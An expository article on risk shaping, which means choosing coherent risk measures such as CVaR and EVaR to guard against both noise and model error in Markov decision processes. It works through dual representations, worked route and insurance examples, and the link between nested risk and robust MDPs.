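# Risk shaping: choosing a risk criterion to guard against model error in sequential decisions

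## The proposal and the two kinds of uncertainty it addresses

Risk shaping is a proposed way to plan under uncertainty when the planner's model may be wrong. It concerns sequential decisions, in which someone acts, sees what happens and acts again, incurring costs along the way. Examples include stock control, investment, machine maintenance and robot navigation. The usual method is to build a probability model of the process, estimate its parameters from data, and compute the plan with the lowest expected cost under that model.

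A plan that minimises expected cost can go badly by chance, when the model is right but an unlikely, high-cost course of events happens anyway. It can also go badly because the model is wrong and those events were more likely than the planner thought. Minimising expected cost guards against neither, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues point out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). The two problems have been given separate remedies. Risk-sensitive planning addresses chance by replacing expected cost with a measure that also counts variability. Robust planning addresses model error by calculating expected cost under the worst of a set of plausible models. Risk shaping is the idea that a single risk measure, chosen carefully, might guard against both.

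### Policies, models and model error

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost C for each state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less, and transition probabilities P(x′|x, a). These give the chance of moving to state x′ after action a in state x, and they depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may use the whole history or only the current state. A policy and a starting state together determine a probability distribution for the total discounted cost Z, which is the sum of the first cost, γ times the second, γ² times the third and so on. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) reviews the classical result that, under mild conditions, a planner who wants only to minimize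 the expected value of Z can do so with one fixed rule that uses only the current state.

All this requires the transition probabilities, which the planner rarely knows. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, gave the name "nominal model" to an estimate from data used in their place. More broadly, the nominal model is whatever probability model the planner uses. Model misspecification is any difference between the nominal model and the process that produces the outcomes, whether from scarce data, a missing variable or a change in the world since the measurements. Stochastic noise is the variation that the nominal model predicts.

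If we fix a model's parameters and simulate many trajectories from the same start, the totals will vary because of noise. If we instead estimate the parameters separately from several data sets and average a huge number of trajectories under each estimate, the averages will also vary, and more simulation will not reduce that spread. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, call the first spread internal variance and the second parametric variance. They measured parametric variance using the records of a mail-order clothing company, which decides every two or three weeks which customers to send a catalogue. They sorted the customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how often, and how much they had spent. They then split 164 million observations on 1.72 million customers into 250 equal parts and estimated a model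 from each part. The model estimated from the full data gave a discounted profit per customer of $28.54, averaged over the states. The 250 separate estimates of this profit had a standard deviation of $0.97 and a 95% interval from $26.59 to $30.49, even though each used about 657,000 observations.

Noise hardly matters for that company because the luck of individual customers averages out across more than a million of them, so the main concern is error in the parameters, which does not average out. An investor with a single portfolio has good reason to worry about both.

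Optimisation adds a further problem, because a search for the lowest estimated cost tends to select actions whose costs have been underestimated. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions, both with a true mean cost of zero. Suppose the planner has n samples of each action, with unit variance, and picks the one with the lower estimated cost. That estimate will on average be 1/√(πn) below the true cost, or about 0.056 with 100 samples. Evaluating the chosen policy on a second, independent sample removes this bias, but the policy may still be the wrong one, and Mannor and colleagues had no general remedy for that.

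A model's error and the loss it causes a planner are different quantities. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) defines the loss as the cost, in the true system, of the policy that is optimal for the wrong model, minus the best cost attainable with full knowledge. A lemma in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) expresses the gap between any policy's true and estimated expected cost as a sum over states and actions. Each term is the effect of the model's error at that state and action, weighted by how often the policy really visits them. The sum is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.98. The loss is at most the size of this gap for the truly best policy plus its size for the policy the planner chose. Errors at states and actions that neither policy visits therefore cause no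 loss, but small errors at frequently visited ones may add up to a large loss.

Model error may also cause no loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a planner who estimates transition probabilities from samples to decide when to replace an engine. With 25 samples per state and action, the estimated optimal value was off by 0.50 on average, and the theoretical bound on that error averaged 14.0. Yet in all 200 simulated data sets the planner found the truly optimal policy, which is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage, so protection against model error would not have improved the decisions.

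### Risk measures and coherence

A risk measure is a function ρ that maps an uncertain cost Z to a single number, where smaller is better. When a planner minimises that number, the measure serves as a risk criterion. The expected cost and the worst possible cost are both risk measures, but each has an obvious fault. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that few passengers would be reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, and that a car that considered only the worst case would stay in the garage. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α lies between the two. It is the mean of the worst α fraction of costs, so α = 1 gives the expected cost and an α near zero gives something close to the worst possible cost.

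Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999, for use in finance, that a sensible risk measure should have certain properties, and they called a measure that has them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone motivate the properties with an imaginary agency that makes a robot's owner deposit the sum ρ(Z) before the robot may operate. In the form most common in work on MDPs there are four:

- Monotonicity: if Z is never larger than W, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W). A robot that costs at least as much in every event cannot need a smaller deposit.
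- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A fixed fee raises the deposit by the amount of the fee.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0. Stating the costs in another currency should rescale the deposit and change nothing else.
- Convexity: ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)W) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(W) for λ between 0 and 1. Dividing a stake between two ventures should not raise the risk, since one may do well when the other does badly.

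CVaR satisfies all four, as do the mean and the worst case, but some popular criteria do not. The mean plus the variance, for example, fails monotonicity. Suppose there are four equally likely disturbances, and one controller has costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another has costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is sometimes lower. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a planner who minimises that sum picks the second because its costs are less spread out. Value-at-risk, which is a quantile of the cost, fails convexity and ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. The entropic risk measure, an exponential average of the cost that control theorists have long used, is convex but fails positive homogeneity,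 so it is not coherent.

The axioms suit some tasks better than others. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid robot whose cost adds a penalty for a tilting torso to a penalty for a wandering gaze. Nobody can run the two parts separately, so it is unclear what diversification would mean. The axioms matter here mainly because they imply that every coherent risk measure equals the largest expected cost over some set of probability distributions.

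### What the 2015 paper proposed

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) introduced risk shaping, but most of the paper is about an algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters step by step in whatever direction lowers the objective. Earlier papers had derived such methods for one risk measure at a time, and this one derived a method for the whole coherent class. Users could then choose any criterion in that class. The paper's first comment on this choice is that it depends on the distribution of costs, how much rare events matter, and what one can estimate and compute.

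The proposal comes in the last paragraph. Tamar and colleagues write that uncertainty in real applications comes from random dynamics and also, perhaps more importantly, from modelling errors, and that a prudent policy should protect against both. Because a coherent risk measure is a worst case over distributions, they believe that a decision maker who shapes the criterion carefully may be able to account for both kinds of uncertainty. They suggest that risk shaping "may be the key for handling model misspecification in dynamic decision making", but add that designing a principled procedure for it is "not trivial" and beyond the scope of the paper.

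This is a conjecture with a mathematical reason behind it. The paper's main theorems concern the computation of gradients, and they give a planner who distrusts a particular model no guidance on which criterion to use. The journal version, *Sequential Decision Making with Coherent Risk*, came out in July 2017. It repeats the proposal almost unchanged, cites one more result that connects risk with robustness, and leaves the procedure open again. (From 2019 the term "risk-shaping" also had another use, for fitting a risk function to data.)

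The gap remained in 2023, when Rigter's thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* presented an algorithm that applies a risk measure at every step of a learned model. Rigter found it unclear how to choose that measure and tuned it, keeping whichever gave the best result on a risk measure of the whole trajectory. This tuning relies on trials in the environment where the policy will be used, which a planner who must act on a doubtful model may be unable to run.

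### The three-asset example

A small experiment by Tamar and colleagues supports the claim that the choice of criterion matters. A trading agent invests in one of three assets. The first two have normal returns with parameters (1, 1) and (4, 6). The third has a Pareto return, always above 1, with exponent 1.5, a mean of 3 and infinite variance. It usually pays a modest return and occasionally an enormous one. The agent picks an asset at random, and training uses 10,000 sampled returns per iteration to shift the probabilities towards whichever asset scores best.

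They trained the agent on three objectives. One was the mean return. Another was the mean minus the standard deviation, which earlier authors had proposed. The last was the mean minus the semideviation, which resembles the standard deviation but counts only departures on the bad side of the mean. (A return is a negative cost, so maximising these scores amounts to minimising the mean cost plus the same deviation.) The exact scores are easy to work out:

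| Asset | Return | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Normal (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| A2 | Normal (4, 6) | 4 | −2 | −0.24 |
| A3 | Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 3 | −∞ | 1.64 |

The figures use 6 as the standard deviation of A2. If it were the variance, A2 would win in every column, but only training on the mean led to A2. Training on the mean minus the standard deviation led to A1, and training on the mean minus the semideviation led to A3.

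Choosing A1 is a mistake because A3 stochastically dominates it, meaning that for any sum, A3 has the better chance of paying more. For instance, A3 returns more than 2 with probability 0.35, against 0.16 for A1. The standard deviation penalises A3 for its rare, enormous gains, even though investors would want them. This is the same lack of monotonicity that the two controllers showed above. The semideviation avoids it because combining it with the mean gives a coherent risk measure.

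The choice of criterion therefore matters a good deal, at least for noise. The experiment doesn't test the effect of model error, because the agent trained on samples from the same distributions that determine its results. It also involves a single decision, so errors can't build up over time. The journal version adds longer problems, including the sale of ten units of stock over fifteen periods. In that problem, training on the mean gave an average cost of 21.14 and a CVaR of 54.29, while training on CVaR at level 0.25 raised the average to 26.41 and cut the CVaR to 42.63. Risk aversion is expected to raise the average cost and reduce the tail in this way, but the price equations again stayed the same throughout, so this problem doesn't test model error either.

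### Changing the costs, disliking noise and doubting the model

Risk shaping changes the function that summarises the costs and leaves the costs themselves alone. A planner can also make a robot more cautious by changing the costs, for example by raising the cost of falling down a staircase and still minimising the expected total. Reinforcement learning has a related practice with a confusingly similar name, reward shaping, which alters the rewards a learner receives. Majumdar and Pavone grant that altering the costs can bring in some sensitivity to rare disasters, but they warn that this quickly becomes "cost function hacking" and that a careless choice can make the robot behave irrationally.

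Dislike of noise is an aversion to variable outcomes whose probabilities one accepts. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the example of a choice between a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.05 and a certain reward of 50. The expected values are equal, but most people take the certain 50, even if they trust the 0.05. Economists describe this preference with a concave utility function. With a square-root utility, for example, the lottery is worth the same as a certain 2.50.

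Doubt about the model is doubt about the 0.05 itself, and it comes in degrees. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish risk, where the planner knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where the planner has several candidate models and does not know which is right. Misspecification in their stricter sense is the case where none of the candidates is right. They derive from axioms a criterion that keeps these concerns apart. In terms of costs, the planner judges an action by

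max over p of { E_p[v(Z)] − min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here Q is the set of candidate models that the planner has substantive reasons for, and p ranges over all probability distributions. The function v represents the planner's attitude to noise. The function c penalizes p according to its distance from the nearest candidate. Low penalties represent a strong fear that every candidate is wrong. If the penalty is infinite for every p outside Q, the planner has no such fear and only the worst candidate counts. The planner can therefore adjust v and c independently.

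A risk measure does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (2021) describes a convex risk measure as how a decision maker who is indifferent to noise but averse to ambiguity would value a loss. Suppose that, under the nominal model, a cost is 100 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. A planner who trusts that probability and uses CVaR at level 0.5 values the cost at 20, as does a planner who cares only about expected cost but fears that the probability may be as high as 0.2.

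Risk shaping depends on this coincidence, which has a drawback. Good data supporting 0.1 would move the doubting planner back towards a value of 10 but give the noise-averse planner no reason to change. The catalogue company has reason to worry about errors in its estimates but little reason to worry about noise, so a criterion that suits its doubts would make no sense as a description of its risk preferences. When both concerns are present, a single setting such as α must reflect their sum, and there is no obvious rule for adding them.

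A procedure for risk shaping would have to establish which errors a given criterion covers. In the catalogue study, for instance, Mannor and colleagues treated any transition absent from the data as impossible, and it is far from clear that a more cautious risk measure could make up for an event the model rules out. The procedure would also have to set how large an error to allow for. Too small an allowance leaves the planner exposed, while too large an allowance sacrifices performance for protection that may be worthless, as with the engine. Finally, the resulting problem must be solvable. Tamar and colleagues saw "no reason to hope" for that except in very limited cases, and they settled for policies that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment improves them.

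## How a risk measure stands for a set of alternative models

A single decision is enough to show how risk measures relate to model error. The planner chooses an action, one of finitely many outcomes ω occurs, and the outcome determines the cost Z(ω). The nominal model gives each outcome a probability p(ω). An alternative model gives it a probability q(ω) instead, and its expected cost E_q[Z] is the sum of q(ω)Z(ω) over all outcomes.

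The connection is a theorem called the dual representation. A risk measure ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of probability distributions such that, for every cost Z,

ρ(Z) = max over q in U of E_q[Z].

The set U is the risk envelope of ρ. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015) note in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* that each coherent measure has exactly one. They add that a version of the theorem for finitely many outcomes appeared in work by Huber from 1981, before the idea of coherence was introduced.

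Anyone who minimises a coherent risk measure is minimising the worst expected cost over a set of models, whether or not they had model error in mind. The true expected cost of the chosen action is at most ρ(Z) if the true probabilities lie in that set, but the theorem gives no guarantee otherwise.

### Why the theorem holds

Any set of distributions that a planner writes down defines a coherent risk measure, which is the largest expected cost under any distribution in the set. Under a fixed distribution q, expected cost satisfies all four axioms of coherence. Taking the largest of several such expectations preserves monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity. It also preserves convexity, because the maximum for a mixture of two costs uses a single q, while the maximum for each cost alone uses whichever q is worst for that cost. If the set contains only two models, adding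 all their mixtures makes it convex but leaves the risk measure unchanged, because the expected cost under a mixture lies between the expected costs under the two models.

To go from a measure to a set, let U contain every list of weights q for which the weighted sum of costs, Σ q(ω)Z(ω), is at most ρ(Z) for every Z. The axioms imply that these weights are probabilities. If one weight were negative, a cost of −1 at that outcome and 0 elsewhere would have a positive weighted sum. But this cost is never above zero, so by monotonicity its risk is at most zero, which contradicts the definition of U. Constant costs of 1 and −1 have risks of 1 and −1, so the weights must sum to 1.

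We still need to show that, for any particular cost Z₀, some member of U gives an expected cost equal to ρ(Z₀). This is where convexity comes in. If we picture ρ as a surface above the space of all possible costs, the region on and above the surface is convex. At any point of the surface there is then a flat sheet, called a supporting hyperplane, that touches the surface there and never rises above it. The slopes of the sheet are a list of weights q with

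ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Z₀) + Σ q(ω)(Z(ω) − Z₀(ω)) for every Z.

Setting Z = 0 gives ρ(Z₀) ≤ Σ q(ω)Z₀(ω). Setting Z = 2Z₀ gives the opposite inequality, because ρ(2Z₀) = 2ρ(Z₀) by positive homogeneity, so ρ(Z₀) = Σ q(ω)Z₀(ω). Substituting this back shows that ρ(Z) ≥ Σ q(ω)Z(ω) for every Z, so q belongs to U and attains the maximum.

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, outline the same proof using the convex conjugate. When Z is a cost, the conjugate is ρ*(q) = sup over Z of {Σ q(ω)Z(ω) − ρ(Z)}. Taking the conjugate twice returns ρ. For a coherent measure, the conjugate is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

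### A choice between two routes

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Route A always costs 10. Route B costs 6, or 60 if the robot slips, and under the nominal model, the probability of a slip is 0.05. The expected cost of B is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 8.7, so a planner that minimises expected cost chooses B.

A planner who uses CVaR at level 0.2 averages the cost over the worst fifth of outcomes, which consists of all the slips (probability 0.05) and enough ordinary trips to make up the other 0.15. That average is (0.05 × 60 + 0.15 × 6)/0.2 = 19.5, so this planner takes A.

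The envelope gives the same figure by a different calculation. For CVaR at level α, it contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the nominal model:

q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every ω.

To find the worst of these distributions, we raise the probability of the costliest outcome to its limit, then that of the next costliest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Only the worst α fraction of outcomes then has any probability, scaled up by 1/α, so the expected cost is the mean cost of that fraction. At level 0.2 the limit is five times the nominal probability, so the slip probability can rise to 0.25, and the expected cost of B becomes 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 60 = 19.5.

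If the slip probability is q, the expected cost of B is 6 + 54q, which reaches 10 when q is 4/54, or about 0.074. The planner should switch to A if the slip probability could be more than 1.48 times the nominal one, which corresponds to CVaR at any level below 0.675. A level of about 0.675 looks like very mild risk aversion, since it averages over the worst two thirds of outcomes, but it is enough here if the planner thinks the true probability could be about 50% higher than the estimate. At level 0.05, a common choice for measuring tail losses, the permitted ratio is 20, so the slip becomes certain and the value of B is 60.

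A car insurance example from Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's tutorial shows the same thing with three outcomes. An uninsured owner has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident that costs $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one that costs $10,000, so the expected cost is $237.50. With a policy that costs $322 and has a $100 deductible, the owner pays $422 if there is an accident and $330 on average. Here, CVaR at level 0.25 is the expected cost if both kinds of accident were four times as likely, which is $950 without insurance and $354 with the policy. At level 0.05, the uninsured figure is $3,250. This is the expected cost in a model where an accident is certain, with probability 0.1 of a major one and 0.9 of a minor one. A driver may have good reasons to care about the worst 5% of outcomes, but few drivers would think their estimates could plausibly be that far off.

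### Other envelopes

Expected cost has the smallest possible envelope, which contains only the nominal model. The worst-case measure has the largest, which contains every distribution over the outcomes that are possible under the nominal model. Most other measures have envelopes between these extremes, and those envelopes differ in shape as well as size.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) limits the total departure from the nominal model and sets no separate limit for each outcome. Its envelope at level α is a ball in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

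KL(q‖p) = Σ q(ω) log(q(ω)/p(ω)) ≤ −log α.

*Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) describes −log α as the furthest an alternative's information content may deviate from the baseline. The measure is the smallest value of (1/θ) log(E[exp(θZ)]/α) over all θ > 0. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2011 as the tightest upper bound on value-at-risk obtainable from Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities.

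EVaR is at least as large as CVaR at the same level. In every model in the CVaR envelope, each outcome is at most 1/α times as likely as in the nominal model. So log(q(ω)/p(ω)) is at most −log α, and so is its average under q, the KL divergence. The KL ball therefore contains the whole CVaR envelope, and may contain much more. At level 0.2 it allows a slip probability of about 0.73, nearly fifteen times the nominal one, and the value of route B is 45.3. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, show that EVaR equals the worst possible cost exactly when the nominal probability of that cost is at least α. For route B this happens at level 0.05 and below.

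The mean-semideviation is the mean plus λ times the semideviation, with λ between 0 and 1. Its envelope limits how unevenly the alternative model rescales the nominal probabilities. If ξ(ω) = q(ω)/p(ω) is the ratio for each outcome and m is the smallest ratio, the condition is

√(E_p[(ξ − m)²]) ≤ λ.

An event with nominal probability p may therefore become at most 1 + λ(1 − p)/√p times as likely. With λ = 1, the limit is 1.7 times for an event of probability 0.5, 5.2 times for one of 0.05 and 10.9 times for one of 0.01. The limit is higher for rarer events, whereas CVaR has the same limit for all events, except that no probability can exceed 1. This may suit a planner who estimates probabilities by counting, because the relative error of such an estimate also grows as the event gets rarer. But the risk measure is not coherent if λ is above 1. Ang and colleagues give the example of a cost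 that is −1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise, whose risk can then be positive even though the cost never is.

Weighted averages of CVaRs are also coherent, and the envelope of the average is the corresponding weighted average of the envelopes. The simplest case gives weight c to the mean, which is CVaR at level 1, and weight 1 − c to CVaR at level α. The ratio q(ω)/p(ω) must then lie between c and c + (1 − c)/α, which limits how far probabilities can fall as well as how far they can rise. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh recommend this combination as a practical compromise, because plans that minimise CVaR alone may perform poorly on average. With more than one level below 1, the limit on how much more likely an event can become depends on how rare it is. An event of nominal probability p can rise to a probability of at most Σ wᵢ min(1, p/αᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on level αᵢ. With equal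 weights on levels 0.5 and 0.05, an event of probability 0.01 may become up to eleven times as likely, and one of probability 0.2 up to 3.5 times.

For route B, all that matters about an envelope is the highest slip probability in it:

| Criterion | Setting | Highest slip probability | Value of route B | Setting at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | none | 0.05 | 8.7 | none |
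| Half mean, half CVaR | level 0.2 | 0.15 | 14.1 | level 0.509 |
| CVaR | level 0.2 | 0.25 | 19.5 | level 0.675 |
| Mean-semideviation | λ = 1 | 0.26 | 20.2 | λ = 0.113 |
| EVaR | level 0.2 | 0.73 | 45.3 | level 0.995 |
| Worst case | none | 1 | 60 | none |

All the settings in the last column allow for a slip probability on route B as high as 0.074. Carrying a setting over from one criterion to another is therefore risky. A planner who moved from CVaR to EVaR and kept the level at 0.675 would raise the highest slip probability guarded against from 0.074 to about 0.33.

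### Penalties in place of limits

An envelope divides models sharply into those that count in full and those that do not count at all. A convex risk measure can treat them more gradually. It must satisfy the axioms of coherence other than positive homogeneity, and it has the form

ρ(Z) = max over q of { E_q[Z] − a(q) },

where a(q) is a penalty for departing from the nominal model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents this next to the coherent case, with rewards in place of costs. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion for misspecified models has the same structure. Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe the convexity of ρ as an expression of aversion to model risk, as opposed to ordinary risk aversion.

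The entropic risk measure, (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], is the case in which the penalty is the KL divergence divided by θ:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)] = max over q of { E_q[Z] − KL(q‖p)/θ }.

To see why, define a tilted distribution q* by multiplying each p(ω) by exp(θZ(ω)) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Writing out the divergence of any q from q* gives

KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − θE_q[Z] + log E[exp(θZ)].

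A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So E_q[Z] − KL(q‖p)/θ is never more than the entropic measure, and equals it when q is q*.

In the route example, A and B have equal entropic risk when θ is about 0.0147. The worst model at that θ has a slip probability of 0.104, higher than the 0.074 in the table. Under that model the expected cost of B is 11.63, and subtracting the penalty of 1.63 gives 10. The tilted distribution therefore should not be treated as the edge of a set of models that the planner considers possible. A larger θ reduces the penalty for departing from the nominal model, so it represents more doubt about that model.

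Without positive homogeneity, the units matter. With θ = 0.01, the value of B is 9.5 and the planner takes it. If all the costs are restated in a unit one tenth the size, so that A costs 100 and B costs 60 or 600, and θ stays the same, the value of B rises to about 309 and the planner takes A. The slip probability in the worst model rises from 0.083 to 0.92. Rescaling θ to match the new units easily fixes this. But the same thing happens when the stakes really are ten times as high, and then the penalty form implies that the planner should consider much larger errors in the slip probability. If the doubt is about how slippery the ground is, the value of the cargo seems irrelevant, and a fixed envelope is a better description.

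### From stated doubts to a criterion

For a single decision, the planner can choose a risk criterion by stating how wrong each of the model's probabilities may be. If the true probability of each outcome can be at most k times the model's probability, the criterion is CVaR at level 1/k. If it must also be at least c times the model's probability, the criterion is c times the mean plus (1 − c) times CVaR at level (1 − c)/(k − c).

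When the limits vary from outcome to outcome, the resulting risk measure may have no familiar name, but it is still coherent and easy to compute. The calculation starts with every probability at its lower limit. It then raises the probability of the worst outcome towards its upper limit, moves on to the next worst, and so on, stopping when the probabilities sum to 1.

Separate limits allow for differences that standard criteria ignore. Suppose a third route, C, costs 6 if a bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, and the nominal probability of a closure is 0.05. Routes B and C then have the same distribution of costs under the nominal model. CVaR, EVaR and the mean-semideviation are all law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on this distribution, so they give B and C the same value at every setting. But the planner may have years of records on the bridge and very few on slips. If closures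 could be at most 1.2 times as likely as in the nominal model and slips at most three times as likely, the worst expected cost is 9.24 for C and 14.1 for B. The planner should then prefer C to A and A to B, which is an order that no law-invariant measure can produce.

An envelope helps guard against model error only if it includes models with a higher expected cost than the nominal one. Ang and colleagues give an example with three equally likely outcomes that cost −1, 0 and 1. Their envelope runs from this nominal model to one in which the zero-cost outcome has probability 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. Every model in the envelope has an expected cost of zero, so for this cost the risk measure equals the nominal mean.

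Stating the doubts separately also helps with the difficulty of using one number for both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the planner dislikes noise and would use CVaR at level β if the model were right, but thinks that outcomes could be up to 1/α times as likely as the model says. The planner could then take the worst CVaR at level β over all models within that limit. Each of these models may raise a nominal probability by a factor of up to 1/α, and CVaR may raise the result by a further factor of up to 1/β. The combined criterion is exactly CVaR at level αβ under the nominal model.

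If the planner evaluates route B using only a β of 0.8 for noise, or only an α of 0.8 for model error, the slip probability is 0.0625 and the value is 9.375, so the planner takes B. If it uses both, the levels multiply to 0.64, which gives a slip probability of 0.078 and a value of 10.22, so the planner takes A. In this simple setting, one criterion covers both kinds of uncertainty, but the planner still needs a separate reason for each of the two levels.

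The algorithm in the 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues can use an envelope that a planner writes down in this way. The envelope must be explicit, with linear equality constraints and convex inequality constraints, and the constraints must vary somewhat smoothly with the nominal probabilities. Upper and lower limits proportional to the nominal probabilities meet these conditions. In a sequential problem, though, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and it is much harder to say how wrong their probabilities might be.

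### Risk measures and uncertainty sets

Robust optimisation often sets limits on uncertain quantities, such as prices or travel times, without assigning them probabilities. The planner chooses an uncertainty set of possible values and prepares for the worst of them. Ang and colleagues discuss the common criticism that the choice of set is arbitrary. The dual representation offers one answer, at least when costs are linear in the uncertain quantities.

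Bertsimas and Brown (2009), in *Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization*, start from the decision maker's risk preferences and show that a coherent risk measure, together with the range of values the uncertain parameters can take, is equivalent to an explicit uncertainty set. For example, suppose the cost is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are decisions and a₁ and a₂ are uncertain unit costs. Under any model q, the expected cost depends only on the means of a₁ and a₂, so the uncertainty set consists of every pair of means that a model in the envelope can produce.

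For example, a haulier sends loads along two roads whose unit costs are (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) in three equally likely scenarios. CVaR at level 2/3 allows each scenario a probability of at most 1/2, so the possible pairs of mean unit costs form a triangle with corners at (1.5, 3), (2.5, 2.5) and (3, 1.5). Sending one load on each road costs 5, 4 or 5, so its CVaR is 5, which is also the cost at the worst point of the triangle, (2.5, 2.5). At level 1 the triangle shrinks to the overall mean, and at level 1/3 it expands so that its corners are the three scenarios.

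*Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets* (Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim, 2009) works in the other direction, from sets to risk measures. It matches uncertainty sets to popular risk measures in finance, then uses suitably defined sets to construct coherent measures, and considers whether the resulting problems are practical to solve. Not every set defines a coherent measure of the haulier's cost. If the haulier takes the highest unit cost on each road separately, the worst point is (4, 4), which no weighting of the three scenarios can produce. One load on each road would then have a value of 8, although it never costs more than 5. This violates monotonicity.

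Planners can also combine sets. Suppose two engineers each propose an envelope. A planner who wants protection under either proposal can minimise the larger of the two risk measures, and the envelope of this measure consists of both sets and all mixtures of their members. A planner willing to rule out any model that either engineer rejects can use the intersection of the sets, if it is not empty. Ang and colleagues show that the resulting measure is the largest coherent one that never exceeds either original. It can differ from the minimum of the two, which may not be convex.

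Converting an envelope to an uncertainty set can lose information. If the haulier's envelope contains only the nominal model, the uncertainty set is the single point (2.33, 2.33). Converting that point back gives every distribution with those means, which may be a much larger envelope. The difference has no effect while costs are linear in the uncertain quantities. The difference can matter if the haulier also pays a penalty when the total goes over budget, because two models with the same means may give different chances of going over.

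## Applying the criterion at each step or to the whole trajectory

In a sequential problem, the planner must also decide when to apply the risk measure. A static risk measure is applied once to the total cost of the trajectory, while a nested one is applied at every step to the cost still to come. The choice does not matter for expected cost, because averaging step by step gives the same answer as averaging the total. For almost every other measure, the choice changes the value of a policy and the set of alternative models that the criterion guards against.

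### Nested risk and rectangular uncertainty sets

With nested risk, the planner works backwards from the end. Let V(x) be the lowest attainable risk of all the costs from state x onwards, and let X′ be the random next state under the nominal model. Then

V(x) = min over a of { C(x, a) + γ ρ(V(X′)) }.

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for solving an MDP, with a risk measure in place of the expectation. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) studied it for a broad class of risk measures and for costs with no upper limit. They proved that, under some continuity conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If the measure is coherent and the horizon is infinite, the policy can use the same decision rule at every time.

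When ρ is coherent, the dual representation turns the recursion into

V(x) = min over a of { C(x, a) + γ max over q in U(x, a) of Σ q(x′)V(x′) },

where U(x, a) is the risk envelope around the nominal transition probabilities P(·|x, a). This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP, in which an imagined opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. The set is rectangular, because the opponent chooses separately for each state and action, and no choice restricts any other.

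Osogami proved this equivalence for problems with a finite number of steps in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012). Two problems are equivalent in this sense if they have the same optimal actions in every state, whatever the parameters. In the simplest theorem, costs are known and the measure is CVaR at level α. Nested CVaR is then equivalent to a robust MDP in which each transition can be at most 1/α times as likely as in the nominal model. Another theorem adds random costs, whose probabilities can be wrong by the same factor, and the planner applies CVaR to the immediate cost as well as to the future value.

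The most general of these theorems covers weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Here a concave function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, determines the uncertainty set. An event with nominal probability t can have a probability of at most g(t). With weight wᵢ on level αᵢ, this is the same limit as for a single decision:

g(t) = Σ wᵢ min(t/αᵢ, 1).

To find the worst case, we sort the next states from highest to lowest cost. We then give the first state a probability of g(p₁), the first two a combined probability of g(p₁ + p₂), and so on.

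Osogami introduced g because CVaR has only one setting, which makes its uncertainty set inflexible. Suppose the next state is bad, middling or good with nominal probabilities 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. Under CVaR at level 0.2, the worst-case probabilities are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so the plan ignores the good state. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at level 0.2, the worst-case probabilities are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. The bad state is three times as likely as in the nominal model, but the good state remains possible. Bäuerle and Glauner call g a distortion function and note that the measure is coherent only if g is concave. The g for value-at-risk jumps from 0 to 1, so value-at-risk does not correspond to any uncertainty set of this kind.

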